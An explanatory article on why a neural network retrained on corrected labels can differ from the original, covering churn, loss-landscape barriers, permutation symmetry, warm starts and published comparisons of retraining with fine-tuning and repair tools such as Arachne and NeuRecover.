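# Replacing a flawed model by retraining it on corrected data: why the new model can differ and what can be lost

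## What it means to replace a flawed model by retraining

A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so errors in the examples tend to become errors in the network. The obvious repair is to correct the data and train a new network from scratch. This may remove the fault, but the new network can also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the correction, because training involves chance and many different networks fit the same data about equally well. Some of these differences are harmless, but others remove behaviour that somebody relied on.

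### Training a network

A network is in effect a long formula. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, multiplies and adds them using many adjustable numbers called parameters, and outputs more numbers. In a classifier, these outputs are scores, one per label, and the label with the highest score is the answer.

*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two intermediate units called neurons, two output scores and eight parameters. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. For the input (3, 4), the first neuron computes 1·3 − 2·4 = −5 and passes on 0. The second computes 2·3 − 1·4 = 2 and passes on 2. The score for label 1 is then 1·0 − 1·2 = −2 and the score for label 2 is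 −1·0 + 1·2 = 2, so the answer is label 2. Real classifiers do the same at a larger scale. SqueezeNet, the image classifier used as an example in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), has 727,626 parameters.

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits the training data. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label in the data. If the network gives labels 1 and 2 scores of −2 and 2, it assigns label 2 a probability of about 98%. The loss on this example is then about 0.02 if the data labels it 2. If the data wrongly labels it 1, the loss is about 4, and training will push the parameters hard towards the wrong answer.

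The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes many small steps, each lowering the loss on a randomly drawn batch of examples. The starting parameters and the order of the data are random. A number called the seed fixes both, but not every source of randomness. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) also lists random alterations of the training images and small irregularities in the hardware.

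Suppose a postal service has a classifier for handwritten digits, and someone finds that one annotator labelled several hundred crossed sevens as fours. Because of these labels, the classifier classifies crossed sevens as fours. The service corrects the labels and trains again.

Some simpler models have a convex loss, meaning it is shaped like a single bowl. If the bowl has one lowest point, every competent training run ends there, so any change in the retrained model must come from the corrected labels. The loss of a neural network is non-convex, meaning it can have many separate low points, and where training ends depends on where it starts and the path it takes. The postal service's new classifier therefore differs from the old one because of both the correction and chance differences between training runs. The resulting difference between models trained by the same recipe on the same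 data is called rerun variation.

Retraining a language model is more complicated because its training comes in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of general text produces a base model. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow some instructions and refuse others. Developers increasingly look for improvements in post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific report of that name. Bad data can enter at either stage. If it entered only in post-training, the developer can go back to the base model and repeat post-training alone, which saves most of the work and gives the old and new models the same base parameters. This is a much milder intervention than retraining from scratch in the strict sense, which starts with new parameters and uses nothing from the old model.

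### Three ways to repair the classifier

The postal service could retrain from scratch on the corrected labels. It could instead fine-tune the old classifier, which means continuing to train it, perhaps on the crossed sevens alone. A training run that begins from the old model's parameters has a warm start. The postal service could also edit the old classifier directly, either by computing which parameters to change or by attaching a small component that handles crossed sevens.

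*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) and *PRUNE* (2025) put retraining and fine-tuning in one category because both methods work through the data. *PRUNE* also counts attached components as a separate category. When the concern is losing behaviour, it makes more sense to separate retraining from fine-tuning, because only retraining discards the old parameters. Fine-tuning is also well known to lose behaviour, because the network forgets some of what it learned from the larger original dataset.

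The large advantage of retraining is that a model that never encountered the bad labels cannot carry any trace of them. Researchers on machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of particular training data, therefore treat retraining as the exact solution against which they judge methods that need less computation. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) calls it the "gold standard" and names the removal of corrupted samples among its uses. It also shows, for image classifiers, that the measured success of an unlearning method can depend heavily on the random seed used to train the original model, so a test with a single training seed may mislead. The retrained model is likewise only one of many that the same procedure could produce.

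### Where the claim comes from

Researchers in several fields have warned that a retrained model may bear little relation to the old one, some with more evidence than others.

Engineers who had to ship new versions of live systems raised the problem of changed predictions early. In the opening section of *Launch and Iterate* (2016), "The Curse of Version 2.0", Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues complained that a new version typically changes many predictions with no net benefit, which disorients users and makes it hard to tell whether the new version is better. They called the share of cases on which two models answer differently "churn".

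Two years later, *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, 2018) explained more exactly why a retrained model can differ, and measured the difference. In their account, the parameters that SGD finds in the non-convex setting depend on the starting point, the order of the data and unpredictable variation in the computing infrastructure, so retraining can change predictions after "a minor (or even no) change". They trained a network to predict clicks on advertisements, using roughly 43 million examples, and then trained it again. The predicted probabilities of the two versions differed by 0.029 on average, while the loss on held-out data stayed within about 0.001 of 0.448 over five repeats. They added that two different versions of a model should differ at least as much as two retrains of one version. The postal service should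 therefore expect the corrected classifier to differ from the old one by at least as much as two retrains of the same classifier would, even if the correction itself does very little.

The literature on repairing networks then used the idea as a reason to avoid retraining. Goldberger and colleagues wrote in 2020 that retraining "may produce a new DNN that is quite different from the original" (DNN stands for deep neural network). A year later, Sotoudeh and Thakur made the stronger claim that retraining can make "arbitrary changes" and in many cases introduces new bugs. Both papers were motivating an alternative to retraining, and neither tests these claims. Goldberger and colleagues edit already trained networks, and Sotoudeh and Thakur compare their repair method with fine-tuning. "Arbitrary" is probably best understood as the absence of a guarantee. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair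 with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* states that neither retraining nor fine-tuning guarantees that the known errors are gone or that no new ones have been introduced.

The strongest wording comes from Achille, Kearns and colleagues at Amazon Web Services. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), which uses "disgorgement" to mean removing both improper data and its effects on a model, says that a retrained model in a larger workflow is "generally not compatible with the original one". It adds that even retraining the same model on the same data can change behaviour enough to disrupt whatever depends on it, and concludes that repairing large systems by retraining would make most of them "essentially unusable". The journal version, *AI model disgorgement* (2024), is more careful. It says behaviour "may generally be significantly different" and limits the warning about unusable systems to frequent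 retraining. Neither version tests the claim about retraining with its own experiment; both cite earlier work on compatibility between model versions. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* is similarly cautious, saying that retraining harms downstream systems if it results in vastly different behaviour.

Whether a retrained model is compatible with an existing workflow depends on what the workflow uses. A photo search that stores the old network's internal vectors breaks if the new network arranges its vectors differently, even if both networks name every photo correctly. A workflow that uses only the names keeps working.

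### Four senses of "unrelated"

Much of the disagreement about the harms of retraining comes from confusing four claims: the new model has different parameters, it lies in a different basin of the loss landscape, it gives different answers on individual cases, and it has different average scores.

The parameters are the easiest to compare and the least informative. If the two neurons in the toy network swap places, each keeping the parameters attached to it, all eight parameters change. The new network is 12 away from the old one by the sum of the absolute changes, one of the distances that Goldberger and colleagues use, yet it computes exactly the same scores for every possible input. Goldberger and colleagues also work out a repair to make the same network give (3, 4) label 1. Changing two parameters by 1 each, a distance of only 2, makes the two scores equal, and the slightest further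 change in the same direction flips the answer. Distance in parameters is therefore a poor measure of how much behaviour changes, which is what users care about, although the case for minimal edits relies on it.

A basin is a region of low loss within which two sets of parameters can be averaged without harm. To test whether networks A and B share one, researchers walk along the straight line between them and look for a rise in the loss L. *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition of this rise, the barrier:

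barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B))

The toy network and its rearranged copy give the same output for every input, yet there is a barrier between them. When their parameters are averaged, all four output parameters become exactly zero, so the averaged network gives both labels a score of 0 whatever the input and can do no better than chance. On the input (3, 4), where label 2 is correct, the loss is 0.018 for each original network and 0.693 for the average, which makes the barrier 0.675.

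Full-size networks behave similarly. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes independently trained networks as distant, unaligned points, and there is often a severe barrier at the midpoint of the line between them. According to work that *BUMP* cites, reordering one network's neurons to match the other's can remove this barrier, so it may reflect little more than how the neurons are numbered. Networks with different parameters can also lie in the same basin. *Model Merging* (2026) recounts experiments by Frankle and colleagues in which two copies of one network continued training with different data orders. When standard image classifiers were copied after an early phase of training, the two copies ended up in the same connected region, with no appreciable barrier between them.

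Most users care most about the answers on individual cases, and average scores give little assurance that correct answers will stay correct after retraining. Cormier and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right 90% of the time and a successor that is right 91% of the time. At best, the successor keeps every correct answer and fixes a further 1% of cases, so churn, the share of cases where the answer changes, is 1%. At worst, the two models never err on the same case. The successor then corrects the old model's errors on 10% of cases but gets wrong another 9% that the old model got right, which are called negative flips, and churn is 19%.

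The same arithmetic works for any pair of classifiers on a shared test set. Churn is at least the difference between their accuracies and at most the sum of their error rates. Two digit classifiers with 99% accuracy can therefore disagree on at most 2% of images, while two with 76% accuracy can disagree on up to 48%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) compares five independently trained networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. All five were about 76% accurate, but their predictions on individual photographs varied dramatically, even on photographs they had classified correctly. The upper limit on churn holds only when each case has one right answer. A language model can phrase a good reply in countless ways, so two models with excellent scores may have hardly a sentence in common.

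Average scores are the coarsest way to compare two models. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note that many researchers count two models as similar when they perform about equally well, but that a single score per model hides finer differences in behaviour.

If two models of the same design have different average scores on the same test, they must differ on some individual cases, and if they differ on individual cases under identical conditions, their parameters must differ. The reverse inferences don't hold. Models with different parameters may still be in the same basin, give the same answers and get the same scores, and models in different basins may also match in their answers and scores. Klabunde and colleagues note that two models that behave alike may have quite different internal activity. They also warn that high agreement on one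 set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that the same models can disagree on unusual ones. If the postal service tests its new classifier only on tidy handwriting, it will learn little about how the classifier handles untidy handwriting.

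## Why retraining does not lead back to the old parameters

Two problems small enough to solve by hand show why retraining leads to a single answer on a convex loss but not on a non-convex one.

### One parameter, one answer

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and predicts y = θx. It learns from three examples, written as (x, y): (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The last label is a mistake and should be 3. Take half the sum of the squared errors as the loss:

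L(θ) = ½[(θ − 1)² + (2θ − 2)² + (3θ − 6)²]

The slope of this loss is 14θ − 23, which is zero only at θ = 23/14, or about 1.64. Correcting the label changes the slope to 14θ − 14 and moves the lowest point to θ = 1.

Each training step subtracts α times the slope from θ, where α is the step size the engineer chooses. With α = 0.05 and the corrected label, each step multiplies the distance between θ and 1 by 1 − 0.05 × 14 = 0.3. After ten steps, a run that starts at −10 is within 0.0001 of 1, and a run that starts at 100 is within 0.001. Fine-tuning the old model means starting at 23/14, so it ends at the same value as retraining from scratch.

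We can find the lowest point without retraining, because it equals the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x². The correction lowers the first sum by 9 and leaves the second at 14, so θ must fall by 9/14.

*Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule for removing examples from a linear regression, which is to divide the slope of the loss on the remaining data at the old parameters by the curvature (the rate at which the slope changes) and subtract the result from those parameters. If the engineer deletes the bad example instead of correcting it, the slope on the other two examples is 5θ − 5, which is 45/14 at the old θ, and the curvature is 5. Dividing gives 9/14, and subtracting this from the old θ again gives θ = 1, because the two good examples already lie on the line y = x.

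For most other convex losses the rule is only an approximation, but its error is bounded if the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. For deep networks, Golatkar and colleagues warn that small changes in the training data can cause large changes in the final parameters. To avoid this, they train an ordinary network on data that nobody expects to withdraw, then freeze it. They use the remaining data to train only a second set of parameters, which affects the output linearly, with a squared-error loss. This makes the loss bowl-shaped again for the second set, so the removal rule applies to it.

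### Two networks for the same four examples

The non-convex problem is "exclusive or", or XOR. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. This gives four training examples. Write ReLU(z) for the operation that replaces a negative z with zero, as the neurons in the earlier toy classifier do. Network A has two neurons and fits all four examples perfectly:

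A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

As in the toy classifier, swapping the two neurons leaves the function unchanged. Here the swap reverses the sign of every parameter inside the brackets. Averaging the two versions sets all of those parameters to zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for a network that always outputs 0.5. The barrier between A and its swapped copy is therefore 0.5. A convex loss would have no barrier, because the loss between two points never rises above the straight line that joins their losses.

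Network B has the same design but different parameters, including a constant of −1 in its second neuron:

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| Input | Correct output | A | A averaged with its swapped copy | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | not in the data | 0 | 0 | 1 |

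B also fits the four examples perfectly, but at (0.5, 0.5) it outputs 1 while A outputs 0. The two networks agree along all four edges of the square whose corners are the training examples, and disagree everywhere inside it. The data provide no basis for choosing between them. The slope of the loss is zero at both, so a training run that reaches either will stay there.

Retraining can remove behaviour that nobody meant to change, mainly because the data don't fully determine the model's behaviour, and the rest depends on the training run. Someone who relied on the output 0 at the centre of the square would lose it if the next run ended at B, and a test on the four training examples would not reveal the change.

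The same thing happens with images. Suppose the top-left pixel is black in all of the postal service's training images, so its input to the network is always 0. The parameters that multiply this pixel then have no effect on the loss, so plain SGD leaves them at their random initial values. If a later digit has an ink spot in that corner, those values affect the network's answer, and a different seed would have given different values.

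In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) describe how networks with different parameters can agree closely on the inputs they receive but differ substantially on others, because real inputs tend to fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs.

### The same function in a different order

A and its swapped copy differ only in the order of their neurons. Reordering neurons without changing the function is possible because of permutation symmetry, and the number of possible orders grows very quickly with network size. Two neurons can be ordered in two ways, and ten in 3,628,800. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) estimate that a plain network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 1 followed by 3,498 zeros equivalent orderings, compared with 1 followed by 82 zeros for the number of atoms in the observable universe. For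 ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, their estimate is about 1 followed by 55,109 zeros.

Training is equally likely to produce any of these orderings. The starting parameters of the neurons in a layer all come from the same random distribution, so a shuffled start is as likely as the original one, and, as Bürgin and colleagues point out, training from a shuffled start ends with parameters shuffled in the same way. Two runs from different random starts have practically no chance of ending with the same parameters, even if they learn exactly the same function. There are other symmetries too. In networks A and B, for example, doubling every parameter that feeds into a neuron and halving the one that leads out of it does not change the output.

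Engineers can remove some of this freedom by design. Bürgin and colleagues analyse networks in which some connections have fixed random values that are the same in every run. Learning a given feature then takes larger parameters in some neurons than in others. Because training tends to favour small parameters, the same neuron tends to learn the same feature each time. In some of these networks, one can average the parameters of two independent runs without reordering the neurons. In others this fails, because the fixed connections make too little difference on the inputs the network receives. Engineers would have to include the fixed connections before training the first model, so this approach does not help with a flawed model already in use.

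### How far two runs can drift apart

Symmetry explains why different starts lead to different parameters, but not why two runs that start almost together would separate. The most useful mathematics for the second question comes from *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015). To study how much a trained model depends on any single training example, the paper analyzes how one training step changes the distance between two runs.

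Their answer uses two quantities, the step size α from the regression example and a number β that limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. The slopes at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between the points. In the regression example, β is 14.

Now let two runs take a step on the same batch of data. If the slopes at their two positions were equal, both would move by the same amount and the distance d between them would stay the same. The slopes can differ by up to βd, and the step multiplies this difference by α, so in general:

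new distance ≤ (1 + αβ) × old distance

If the loss is convex and α is at most 2/β, the step cannot increase the distance between two runs. In the regression example, this limit is 2/14, or about 0.14. With α = 0.05, each step shrinks the distance to 0.3 times its previous value. With α = 0.2, each run overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side, and the distance grows by a factor of 1.8 per step.

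Without convexity, we can only guarantee that each step multiplies the distance between the two models' parameters by at most 1 + αβ, and these factors compound. If αβ = 0.01, each step can increase the distance by at most 1%, so the distance can grow by a factor of up to 2.7 over 100 steps, 145 over 500 steps and nearly 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

These figures are upper bounds, not forecasts. The two runs would reach them only if they stayed on opposite sides of a ridge for all 1,000 steps, with the loss curving downwards between them as sharply as β allows. In most directions a real loss is flatter than that or curves upwards. Explosive growth is mathematically ruled out for a convex loss with suitable step sizes, but not for a neural network.

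Hardt and colleagues then apply this to two datasets that differ in one example out of n. Each time training draws that example, the distance between the runs can grow by up to 2αL, where α is the step size and L is the steepest slope the loss can have. If the loss is convex, these increases add up, and the expected distance is at most 2L/n times the sum of the step sizes. If the loss also curves upwards by at least γ everywhere, and the step size is constant and small enough, the expected distance is at most 2L/(γn) however long training lasts.

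On a non-convex loss, later steps can multiply any difference between the two training runs, so an early difference can do much more harm than a late one. The bound for this case requires the steps to shrink over time. It also relies on training usually running for a long time before it draws the one changed example, by which point the steps are small.

The postal service cannot count on such a delay. If it corrects 300 of 60,000 labels and trains on batches of 128 images, the first batch has about a 47% chance of containing a corrected label, and the first ten batches are almost certain to contain at least one. The correction therefore changes the run almost from the start, even if the postal service reuses the old seed.

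### One changed parameter

Experiments confirm that networks are most sensitive at the beginning of training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) gave two copies of a network the same starting parameters, trained them with different data orders and different random alterations of the images, and measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of trained parameters. One of the networks was ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each trained copy was right about 92% of the time, but along the line between them the error rose to the level of random guessing.

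The other networks behaved the same way, except for LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For LeNet, the error between the copies rose by less than a percentage point. The postal service's classifier might behave like LeNet if the new run reuses the old starting parameters. Even then, two networks in the same basin can disagree about individual digits.

The amount of training two copies must share to end in the same basin depends on the network. Frankle and colleagues put it at about 3% of the run for ResNet-20 and about 20% for ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet collection. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain why they end in the same basin. To check this, the researchers repeated the test on two of the smaller networks and gave the copies a full-length training run after the split. The results were indistinguishable from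 before, so the state of the network at the split is the likelier explanation.

In these experiments the two copies received different data throughout, so the results do not show how small a disturbance is enough to make them end up different. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed that randomness. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, and added a small amount of noise to the copy's parameters. Then they trained both to the end with the same batches, the same image alterations and deterministic computation. Without the added noise, the two networks came out identical, so any difference at the end had to come from the noise.

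They measured the difference in several ways, including the barrier in the training loss and the straight-line distance between the parameters. To calculate the barrier, they subtracted an average of the two networks' losses weighted by position on the line between them, instead of the plain average. Both networks had nearly the same loss, so this choice made no practical difference.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, noise at 0.01% of the scale of the starting parameters created a large barrier if added at the start of training. The researchers then restricted the noise to fewer and fewer parameters, until they were changing only one out of roughly a million. The network still ended in a different basin, separated by a barrier, although the change was well below the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces.

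The sensitivity fades quickly. The same disturbances produced much smaller barriers when they came 0.5% of the way through training, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000. Halfway through, only very large disturbances, at 10% of the starting scale, still produced a barrier. A wider, shallower network with a longer warm-up (the opening phase in which the step size gradually rises) was more stable, but a disturbance at the start still produced a barrier.

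The tiny change could have only led the neurons to settle in a different order. To check, Kwok and colleagues searched for the reordering of one network's neurons that best matched the other network, then measured the barrier again, but it did not fall. They take this as a sign that the two networks had learned different functions, though they acknowledge that a better search might have found a reordering that worked. Comparisons of the networks' internal activity on the same images support their interpretation. The activity differed more when the disturbance was earlier or larger, and when the barrier was higher. The evidence for a real difference in function is fairly strong but not conclusive.

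Neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially during training, although the bound of Hardt and colleagues might suggest that they would. The curves for small and large disturbances were so similar that Kwok and colleagues averaged them. The bound still holds, since it only limits growth from above, but it describes the actual growth poorly. Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open. One possible reading is that a disturbance of any size at the start puts the copy on a different course, and the two courses then separate at a rate that depends little on the disturbance's size.

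Networks that have had a good deal of training are much harder to move into a different basin. In one test, the researchers pretrained a ResNet-50 on one set of photographs and fine-tuned it on another. A disturbance at 0.001% of the starting scale, made at the beginning of fine-tuning, left the two copies 39.4 apart in parameters, but the barrier between them was 0.00. A disturbance a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart, again with no barrier. In both cases, the copies ended up in the same basin with different parameters.

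This suggests that a language-model developer who repeats only post-training from the base model will usually, though not always, end up closer to the old model than one who repeats everything. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, from three stages of its pretraining. On two of five tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. When they fine-tuned OLMo, a model with about a billion parameters, on mathematics problems, longer pretraining also sometimes reduced stability. The reason for the reversal is unclear, and both models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

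### What reordering the neurons can undo

According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, the loss typically stays low on the straight line between two networks' parameters only if the networks shared an early phase of training or their neurons have been matched. A model retrained from scratch shares no early training with the old one, so their neurons would typically have to be matched.

Two networks with a barrier on the straight line between them may still be connected by a curved path that avoids it. Frankle and colleagues cite earlier work that found such paths, with nearly constant loss, between image classifiers trained from different random starts. Different basins in the sense used here may therefore belong to one connected region of low loss, but averaging the parameters of two networks from different basins would still produce a network with higher loss.

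Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways to match neurons. The first runs the same data through both networks and pairs the neurons that respond most alike. The second needs no data and pairs neurons with similar incoming and outgoing parameters. Finding the best such pairing is computationally intractable for networks with more than two layers, so the method improves the pairing one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, which takes seconds to a few minutes. The third trains the pairing to minimise the loss of the averaged network. It gives the best results but takes by far the most computation.

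These methods were the first to remove the barrier entirely between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. However, the networks were very wide, with up to 32 times the usual number of neurons per layer, and at normal width a barrier remained. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%.

Later tests have been less favourable. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) found a much bigger drop in performance after matching and averaging than Ainsworth and colleagues had reported. In *BUMP*, the barriers between ResNet-20 networks of one or two times the normal width were still large after matching. At 16 times the normal width, however, the same researchers found that moving a tenth of the way from one matched network towards the other raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, while moving the same fraction towards a random point had no effect.

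Transformers, the design behind today's language models, have further symmetries, so reordering neurons is not enough to match two of them. Each layer of a transformer reads from a shared internal vector and adds its result back to it. Rotating this vector and adjusting the surrounding parameters to compensate leaves every output unchanged. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small transformers from different starting points and searched for the best match, first with reordering alone and then with rotations as well.

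| Networks | Barrier without matching | With reordering only | With rotations as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Image transformers, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 language models | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

For the language models, a barrier of 4.35 means that the averaged network typically gives the correct next piece of text about 1/77 of the probability that the original networks give it. With a barrier of 0.41, it gives about two thirds. The improvement is large, but the models had only six layers, and Theus and colleagues had to train the match on the task itself.

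A good part of the apparent distance between independent runs comes from how the parameters are written down, and accounting for each wider class of symmetries has removed more of it. How much will remain is unknown. Ainsworth and colleagues note that failing to find a suitable reordering never proves that none exists, because there are too many to check. They also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can align, although ordinary SGD would be unlikely to produce it. Networks A and B are another such pair. The mean squared error halfway between them is 0.53, whether or not A's neurons are swapped.

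A low barrier is also weaker evidence than it appears that two networks are the same. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found that very wide networks can be averaged with little drop in accuracy even without matching their neurons. For ResNet-20 at 32 times the normal width, averaging lowered accuracy by about 2.7 percentage points without matching and 5.1 points with it, a difference well within the variation between trials. They also had to rescale the averaged network's confidence to bring the loss barrier close to zero.

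Their explanation is that each wide network uses only a few of the directions available to it, and two independent networks mostly use different ones. The averaged network then contains both sets of directions at reduced strength, and its answers are close to those obtained by adding the two original networks' scores. Combining scores this way can work well even when the two networks disagree about many individual cases. Two networks that have learned quite different things can therefore pass the test for a shared basin, at least when they are this wide.

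Matching also cannot restore lost behaviour, because it changes the new network's parameters without changing its output for any input. If the postal service's new classifier has begun to read slanted ones as sevens, it will still do so after a perfect match with the old classifier.

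## Choosing between retraining and changing the old model

Retraining from scratch discards the old parameters, so the owner of a flawed model first has to decide whether that is necessary. The answer depends largely on which effects of the flaw must be removed. If the postal service only needs its classifier to read crossed sevens as sevens, it can change the existing one. But if it must remove every effect of the bad labels, including those nobody has noticed, it is hard to be sure that a changed version of the old classifier is free of them.

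### Continuing from the old parameters

The mildest change is a warm start on the full corrected dataset. With a convex loss, this loses nothing, as the regression example showed. One might expect networks to behave similarly, since the corrected data are nearly identical to the old data.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that they often don't. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on half of a dataset until it had converged, then continued on the whole dataset. For comparison, they trained the same design on the whole dataset from a random start. The two procedures fitted the training images about equally well, but their accuracy on new images differed. These are the results with Adam, a common variant of SGD:

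| Model and data | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, photographs of house numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The warm start barely affected logistic regression, which has a convex loss. Of these tasks, reading house numbers is the closest to the postal service's, and there the warm start lowered accuracy negligibly with Adam but by about two percentage points with plain SGD. All the accuracies are low partly because Ash and Adams did not randomly alter the training images. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) reports that the gap between warm-started and freshly trained models persists when training includes such alterations.

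Ash and Adams also found that the gap shrinks as the first round of training includes more of the data, so starting from half is a severe test. The postal service is changing only 300 of 60,000 labels and would probably lose little. This is an extrapolation, because their experiments added new images and never corrected old labels. Repeated warm starts are riskier. When Ash and Adams added 1,000 images at a time and continued from the previous parameters each time, the gap widened as the data accumulated.

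They trace the problem to an imbalance between the old and new images. By the end of the first round, the loss on the old images is almost zero, so they hardly affect the parameters, while the new images affect them strongly. Some combinations of step size and batch size closed the gap, but most of the warm start's advantage was lost, because training took about as long as it did from a random start and the final parameters had little correlation with the ones it started from.

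Their remedy, "shrink and perturb", multiplies every old parameter by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise before training continues. In the toy classifier, multiplying all eight parameters by 0.6 changes the scores for the input (3, 4) from −2 and 2 to −0.72 and 0.72. The answer is still label 2, but its probability falls from 98% to 81%, so the example's loss rises and its gradient becomes about six times as large. In the experiment with batches of 1,000 images, shrinking by 0.6 matched the accuracy of random starts and trained much faster.

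Later work broadly supports shrink and perturb, although its benefit depends on the network. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) found that methods like it worked well on VGG-16, a larger image classifier, but helped only marginally on smaller models. Penalties on large parameters showed the opposite pattern. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on 70 classes of images and then on 100. Continuing to train the old model was slower and less accurate than retraining from scratch. They then combined shrink and perturb with a penalty for moving far from the original random parameters, a shorter step-size schedule and less frequent sampling of the easiest and hardest old images. Together these matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch with up to 2.7 times less computation.

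If the postal service changed its sampling after correcting the labels, it would have to make sure that it did not sample the corrected sevens less often, because mislabelled images are often among the hardest to learn.

These experiments measure accuracy and training time, so they don't show how many individual answers stay the same after a warm start. The basin experiments by Kwok and colleagues give some reason to expect the new model to resemble the old one more than it would after a random start. A warm start also carries the fault into the new run. After its parameters are shrunk, the classifier still classifies crossed sevens as fours until training on the corrected labels changes this, and no test can show that training has removed every effect of the old labels.

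### Fine-tuning and editing, counted case by case

Fine-tuning on the faulty cases alone takes far less computation than retraining, since it needs only a small set of images. But the loss then covers only those images, so it doesn't penalise a parameter change that makes the model classify a crossed seven correctly but misclassify an ordinary nine. Sotoudeh and Thakur use the term "drawdown" for when a model forgets earlier learning in this way.

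Two papers counted the damage, and both compare their own repair tool with something they call retraining. They mean different things by it.

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) tested a tool named Arachne. It takes a few misclassified images and finds the parameters in the last layer that contribute most to the errors. It then tries 100 candidate sets of new values for those parameters, scoring each by how many of the misclassified images it fixes and how many of 200 correctly classified images stay correct. It moves the candidates towards the best values found so far and repeats the search. The paper uses "retraining" to mean 5 or 20 passes over the same small set of images, five misclassified and 200 correctly classified. The resulting network was slightly more accurate than the old one. A new network could not have learned the task from 205 images,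 so the training must have continued from the old parameters, which makes it fine-tuning.

In *NEURECOVER* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022), retraining means starting again from the initial state, for as many passes as the original run, but with more data. Tokui and colleagues added the images from a reserved set that the old network had misclassified, and a sample of those it had classified correctly. Their own tool, NeuRecover, searches for new parameter values as Arachne does, but uses the training history to choose which parameters to change. It selects those that changed a lot in the last pass of training and that affect images the network had just begun to get wrong, and leaves alone those that affect images it had just begun to get right.

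The table gives average results on test sets of 10,000 images. The counts for Tokui and colleagues follow from the percentages they report.

| Test | Method | Errors fixed | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues, clothing images | Arachne | 67 | 89 |
| | Fine-tuning | 141 | 122 |
| Sohn and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Arachne | 106 | 98 |
| | Fine-tuning | 549 | 452 |
| Tokui and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8-layer network | Arachne | 331 | 1,039 |
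| | NeuRecover | 152 | 371 |
| | From scratch, with added data | 970 | 825 |
| Tokui and colleagues, CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Arachne | 209 | 308 |
| | NeuRecover | 320 | 330 |
| | From scratch, with added data | 692 | 409 |

Fine-tuning introduced errors across a wide range of classes. On CIFAR-10, Sohn and colleagues were trying to stop the network from labelling cats as dogs. Fine-tuning corrected about 200 cat images, but it also made the network misclassify about 80 automobiles and 89 horses that it had previously classified correctly. Arachne corrected about 90 cat images, and roughly half of the new errors it caused were on dogs, the class most easily confused with cats.

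Retraining from scratch fixed the most errors in both of the tests by Tokui and colleagues shown here, and it gave the highest accuracy in all nine of their comparisons with NeuRecover at ten training passes. It also broke hundreds of correct answers, and on the 8-layer network it broke almost as many as it fixed. NeuRecover broke a smaller share of correct answers in six of the nine comparisons.

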